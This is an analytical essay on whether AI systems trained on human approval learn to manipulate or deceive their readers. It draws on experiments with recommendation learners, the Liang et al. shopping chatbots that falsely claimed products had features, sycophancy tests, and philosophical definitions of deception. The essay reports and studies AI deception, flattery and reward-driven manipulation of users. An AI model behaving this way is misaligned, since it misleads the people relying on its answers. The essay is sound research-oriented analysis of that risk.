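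If a model writes more carefully after a note tells it that specialists will evaluate its answers, that is weak evidence of a plan, because the model could have learned from its reading that people write more carefully for specialists. A better experiment would use a preference that no text describes. For example, the note could say that evaluators have begun to prefer answers with an even number of sentences, without asking the model to please them. Imitating the way people write for specialists would not lead a model to do this. But a model that did it might have learned to follow instructions and taken the note as a hint. Behaviour alone may not show whether a model is aiming at approval or doing something that happens to bring it.

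The private reasoning that Williams and colleagues read doesn't settle the question either, since such reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. The argument about oracles doesn't require settling it. A model that represents its reader would be harder to test, because it could adapt to her within a conversation. But a model's answers can end up fitted to what readers will believe whether or not it represents them.

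### Russell's click-maximising algorithm

The best-known claim that software has learned to change minds concerns social media. Russell says that the algorithms that choose posts are typically designed to maximise the probability that users click. He says they do this by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable, rather than by simply showing them what they already like, and that users with extreme political views are easier to predict. In his words, the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

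He doesn't assume that these algorithms plan, and he calls them not particularly intelligent. But his claim requires them to learn from more than the next click. Suppose that a feed can show either moderate or extreme posts today, and that extreme posts make a user more likely to click tomorrow.

| Posts shown today | Clicks today, per 100 posts | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
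| Extreme | 25 | 50 | 75 |

An algorithm trained on both days' clicks learns to show extreme posts. If extreme posts had no effect on the user, tomorrow's clicks would be 30 whichever posts it showed today, and the same algorithm would learn to show moderate ones. It passes the adaptation test because its choice depends on whether extreme posts change the user. An algorithm trained only on today's clicks shows moderate posts whether or not posts change people.

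Now suppose that extreme posts get 35 clicks today instead of 25. The short-sighted algorithm then shows them too, and its users become more extreme. But it would have shown the same posts even if they had no effect on anyone's opinions, so the change in its users is a side effect. Finding that a platform's users have become more extreme is therefore not enough to confirm Russell's explanation. A researcher would also have to show that the platform would have chosen different posts if the posts had not affected people's opinions.

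### When a short-sighted learner looks ahead

An algorithm trained only on immediate reward should be unable to make this kind of investment. Krueger and colleagues tested this assumption with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

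Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. In the feed, cooperating is like showing a post that gets fewer clicks today but makes the user easier to please tomorrow. The researchers trained their learners to care only about the current step, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

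Simple learners defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which they had also used in their prediction task. This method replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Cooperation became common, especially with large populations and frequent replacement.

Cooperation appeared even when learners were replaced after every step, so the credit that longer comparisons give to slower benefits can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think a correlation was responsible. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit, so the highest-scoring learners tend to be cooperators, and copying them tends to spread cooperation.

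Q-learning, the standard algorithm that also failed this test, could go wrong in a similar way without any copying. It estimates each move's value from the rewards that followed that move. When it was mostly cooperating, its cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, and when it was mostly defecting, its defections tended to follow defections and earn −0.5. Comparing these rewards could make cooperation look like the better move. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

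Krueger and colleagues also applied population-based training to their simulated news site, using 20 learners that predicted what each user would click. The training made the predictions accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the opportunity to shift users' interests.

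The site also became easier to predict because users who disliked the article at the top of the page came back less often. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining visitors were usually of one type. A system can thus improve its score by losing the people it serves badly, without changing anyone's mind. The same could happen to an oracle. If users who dislike flattery stopped using a flattering chatbot, its average rating would rise.

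The researchers emphasise that they wrote the influence on users into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real feeds affect people. It does show how a change in the training method can bring out behaviour that the reward already favoured. Russell's account of recent politics would need evidence from real platforms.

An oracle trained on approval involves no such complications, because its reader rates the answer right after reading it. The argument about oracles does not depend on Russell being right about social media.

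### Systems that the argument doesn't reach

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design for the kind of system the objection describes. Their *Scientist AI* would explain and predict what it observes, attach probabilities to its answers, and have no goals of its own. If asked about the headache, it might give a probability for each possible cause, based on what happened to earlier patients with the same symptoms. Its developers would train it on those patients' outcomes, not on anyone's opinion of its answers.

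The argument doesn't apply to a system whose training would produce the same answers even if its readers became more gullible or began to prefer good news. But a prediction can come true because people act on it, and the developer still has to keep that effect out of the training data.

Another difficulty is that someone will choose which predictor to sell. If a company trains 20 versions that are equally accurate on its tests and releases the one that users rate highest, it is selecting for approval. A single choice like this has a weak effect, because picking one version out of 20 can carry at most 4.3 bits of information about users' tastes (log₂ 20). Five yes-or-no comparisons could carry more, and RLHF may use hundreds of thousands. But if the company builds each generation from the previous winner, the effects of these choices add up, as they do in evolution.

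A program could also use a predictor as a reward model, having it predict how much the woman would approve of each of a thousand answers and then showing her the answer with the highest predicted approval. The predictor would only predict, and the program around it could be a few lines long, but together they would perform best-of-N selection on her approval.

The argument also does not apply to language models that have only learned to continue text. Their training did not select answers for their effect on readers, so they would give the same answers however readers reacted. They may still be persuasive and wrong, because they learned from text that people wrote to win an audience's approval, and text that pleased its readers is more likely to have been copied and preserved.

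In the next stage of the usual training process, a model imitates examples of good answers. If editors chose the examples by checking the facts, approval played no part. But if they chose answers that customers had liked, imitation has the same effect as a reward, as it did in El and Zou's experiments.

Most commercial chatbots have been trained in several of these ways, and also on results that software can check. A model may therefore have learned to write correct programs by training on test results, and to explain them by training on people's ratings. A user reading the explanation can't easily tell which kind of training produced it.

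## Does the argument count all teaching and advice as manipulation?

Human teachers also learn from the reactions they get. A teacher explains fractions, sees blank faces, tries another explanation, and the next year reuses the one that worked. She chooses her words for their effect on her pupils' beliefs, and her job may depend on whether pupils and parents approve of her. Much the same is true of doctors and authors. A critic can therefore object that if selecting answers by the beliefs they produce is manipulation, all these people are manipulators, and if it isn't, the argument is no objection to oracles in particular.

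The critic is right that influence alone can't be the problem. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises the case of a maths-teaching program against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. The program puts exercises in the order that helps students learn most. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't pursue that incentive.

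A safety method that targets all influence can also remove honest informing. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a game in which one player sees a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on it. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a wrong bet. They then applied a path-specific objective, which removed the signaller's reward for influencing the bet. The signaller no longer learned to deceive, but it didn't learn to inform either, and its partner had to guess. They got honest signals with a different method, which needs a definition of deception so that it can check each candidate policy and keep the best one that passes.

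### Definitions of manipulation and deception

Philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

One version of the first account, common in AI research, is that manipulation is hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would still call that manipulative. An approval-trained chatbot doesn't need to hide anything either, since the woman with the headache may know that the company wants her to press thumbs-up.

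The trickery account has a different problem. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. This describes a confidence trickster, but a chatbot can learn to sound sure of itself without knowing that its reasons are bad.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four features that a definition might use, along with the difficulties of each.

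| Feature | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person raise the system's reward? | The maths program has such an incentive too |
| Intent | Does the system reason or plan about how its behaviour serves an objective? | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change her? | She may be unaware of many things, and it is unclear which ones matter |
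| Harm | Is she worse off than she would otherwise have been? | People disagree about which changes in belief are harmful |

Deception is narrower, and researchers have defined it more exactly. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition from work by Ward, Everitt and colleagues. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. It intentionally causes the other's decision.
2. The other falsely believes the statement.
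3. It doesn't believe the statement itself.

Belief and intention here are facts about behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the statement to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another.

In their example, a defender is strong nine times in ten, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point for doing what suits it, which is standing firm if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Suppose the attacker attacks only those who retreat. A weak defender then gets 2 points by standing firm and 1 by retreating, so it stands firm and the attacker takes it for a strong one. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat and get all 3 points.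 It therefore stands firm in order to prevent the attack, which makes the outcome intentional.

This defender stands firm whether it is strong or weak, so by the definition it doesn't believe that it is strong, even when it is. An agent can therefore meet the third condition by sending the same signal whatever the facts are, without believing the opposite of what it conveys. Many approval-trained answers fit this description. They fit the condition about intention less well, because it depends on how the agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. Training adapts in this way, but a finished chatbot may not.

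### Indifference to the truth

*On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) describes a speaker who says whatever suits him and doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter ignores it. What he says may even be correct. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and wrong only in how it was made. Bullshit can also be carefully crafted. Frankfurt mentions people in advertising and politics who use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word right.

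Of these accounts, Frankfurt's best fits a system selected by approval. When the reader can't check the answers, it follows mathematically that training doesn't change the proportion of true answers among those that leave her in the same belief state. Selecting for lies would lower that proportion, and selecting for truth would raise it.

Frankfurt's account doesn't fit in one respect, because his bullshitter tries to hide his indifference to the truth and a training procedure isn't trying to hide anything. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a distinction by Hicks and colleagues between "hard" bullshit, which misleads people about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which is only indifferent to the truth. The argument about oracles requires only the soft kind.

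In Michael Klenk's similar account, a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals any reasons to the person he influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this account for an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever gets more people to buy or vote as intended. It also suggests that such an algorithm may be manipulative when its designers took too little care to keep it from manipulating people. The fault in approval training would then lie with the developer who chose the reward. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible, however unpredictable their systems become.

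### Changing the facts, then the reader

A good teacher depends on approval but still cares about the truth, and a test can distinguish such teaching from answers selected purely for approval. The test is this report's own synthesis, not a proposal from any author above. It starts with an answer that a reader accepts. The first step is to change the facts, along with the adviser's evidence about them, while keeping her reactions fixed, and see whether the answer changes. The second is to restore the facts and change what she would accept, as in the shopkeeper example. An answer that informs her changes with the facts, while one selected purely for her approval changes with what she will accept.

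Suppose the woman with the headache asks both a doctor and a chatbot. The chatbot is an invented extreme case, trained only on the ratings of people who can't check its answers.

| Situation | Doctor's answer | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eye strain explains her symptoms, and she hopes it is nothing | "It's probably eye strain." | "It's probably eye strain." |
| Eye strain can't explain her symptoms, and she hopes it is nothing | "Go to hospital today." | "It's probably eye strain." |
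| Eye strain explains her symptoms, but she fears the worst and distrusts reassurance | "It's probably eye strain," with a longer explanation | "This could be serious." |

In the first situation, the two answers are identical and equally reasonable, so nobody could tell them apart by reading them. They differ only when the facts or the woman's hopes change.

The doctor also adapts to her patient, explaining more to a frightened one. The answer should therefore be judged by the belief it leaves behind, not by its wording. This also covers misleading truths. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by mentioning recent crashes, all of them real. If there had been no crashes, he would still have tried to make the flight seem dangerous by saying something else.

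Liang and colleagues, who trained shopping chatbots on immediate and hindsight ratings, came close to carrying out the first half of the test on the models trained on immediate ratings. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the chatbot had no information about the feature. The customer could see only the prices. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

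| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the claim was 76 percentage points more common when it was true than when it was false. After training, the gap was 30 points, so the chatbot's claims still depended on the facts, but much less. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model took to be true. They concluded that training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, without making it more confused about what was true. Both models they tested this way were small and are now old, and the researchers used another language model to classify the claims.

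To measure indifference, they propose a *Bullshit Index*:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. An honest speaker has an r near 1 and a consistent liar has an r near −1, so both get an index near 0. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to his beliefs gets an index of 1. A liar's answers also change when the facts do, so the test must also require an informative answer to change in the right direction.

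Sycophancy tests, such as the quiz questions Shapira and colleagues used, come close to the second half of the test because they vary the user's opinion while keeping the correct answer the same.

For some questions the two changes can't be separated. If someone asks which novel she would enjoy, the answer should depend on her taste. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Asking in advance is the better safeguard, because a person may approve of a change in her beliefs only because it has already happened.

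### Professors and their students' ratings

The test separates good teaching from selection by approval, but both may apply to real teachers. Many American universities use students' evaluations to help decide whom to promote. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) investigated what earns teachers good evaluations.

The question is usually hard to study because students choose their professors, so popular professors may attract better students. At the United States Air Force Academy, the registrar assigns students to sections of the required courses at random with respect to ability. Carrell and West had records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, and for 421 professors. In introductory calculus, every section had the same syllabus and exams, and each professor marked one question for the whole course, so a lenient professor couldn't raise her own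 students' grades above the others'. All students then had to take further courses that required calculus, such as aeronautics and electrical engineering.

Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses, then compared both estimates with the professor's average evaluations.

| Professors' rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
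| Evaluations and results in calculus | 0.36 |
| Evaluations and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

Students gave higher ratings to professors whose students did well in calculus, but those students tended to do worse in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for evaluations. Even when students rated how much they had learned, higher ratings went with worse later results. A student answering that question reports a belief about her own knowledge before later courses have tested it.

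A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by only about 5% of a standard deviation, whether in calculus or in later courses. The underlying relation between improvements in calculus and in later courses was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West reported only that evaluations were "poor predictors" of later results. The safer conclusion is therefore that professors did not get higher evaluations for producing lasting learning, rather than that they got lower ones.

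The study also doesn't show that popular professors were manipulating anyone, and Carrell and West can only speculate about what caused their results. Less experienced professors, whose students did better in calculus and worse later, may have taught more closely to the exam, which every professor saw in advance. Students with disappointing calculus grades may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for them.

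The critic's dilemma therefore leaves out a possibility. The argument applies to teachers to the extent that a university selects them by approval, but it is an objection to that way of selecting them, not to a teacher changing her students' beliefs.

### What restrains a human adviser

The critic can reply that doctors and teachers have always depended on approval, yet most still give honest advice. Their mistakes may come to light, which hurts their reputations, and their professions teach them standards. A chatbot has some counterpart to each of these restraints.

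If a doctor sends a patient home and the patient collapses, the doctor may well hear about it. A rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect what the rater discovers later, so later discoveries affect training only if developers include them, as they do with hindsight ratings. But bad teaching or advice from people isn't reliably discovered either. A student who struggles with aeronautics may never blame her calculus professor, and by then she has already filled in the course evaluation.

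Concern for reputation influences the company that makes the chatbot, as the quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update suggests. But only faults that people notice and trace to the company can damage its reputation. The same is true of a doctor, although a doctor who sees the same patients for years has more chances to be found out.

Professional standards can affect what people do even when nobody will check. Frankfurt observes that, for most people, the fact that a statement is false is in itself a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. He also quotes a verse by Longfellow about builders who took great care over parts of their work that no one would see. Approval can't reward such care, because evaluators don't see its results.

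A chatbot can still have something like a professional standard. It may have learned habits of accuracy in its early training, and its developers may reward correct answers directly, although a reward for approval can outweigh both. Frankfurt suspects that people's standards can weaken too, since someone who regularly says whatever suits him may lose the habit of paying attention to the facts.

Teaching differs most clearly from training a chatbot in the amount of selection. The professors in Carrell and West's data taught an average of about seven sections of 20 students, so a typical professor could have received at most about 140 evaluations. A reward model may learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and training then uses it to score a huge number of answers. A professor can't give the same class eight versions of a lecture and keep the one the students like best, but best-of-N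 selection does this with every answer. A weakness in the evaluators' judgement that barely affects how a professor teaches could therefore dominate what a chatbot tells people.

A chatbot is also much easier to test than a professor. Its developer can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing only the facts or only what the user hopes to hear, and can change the reward if the answers shift with the user's hopes.
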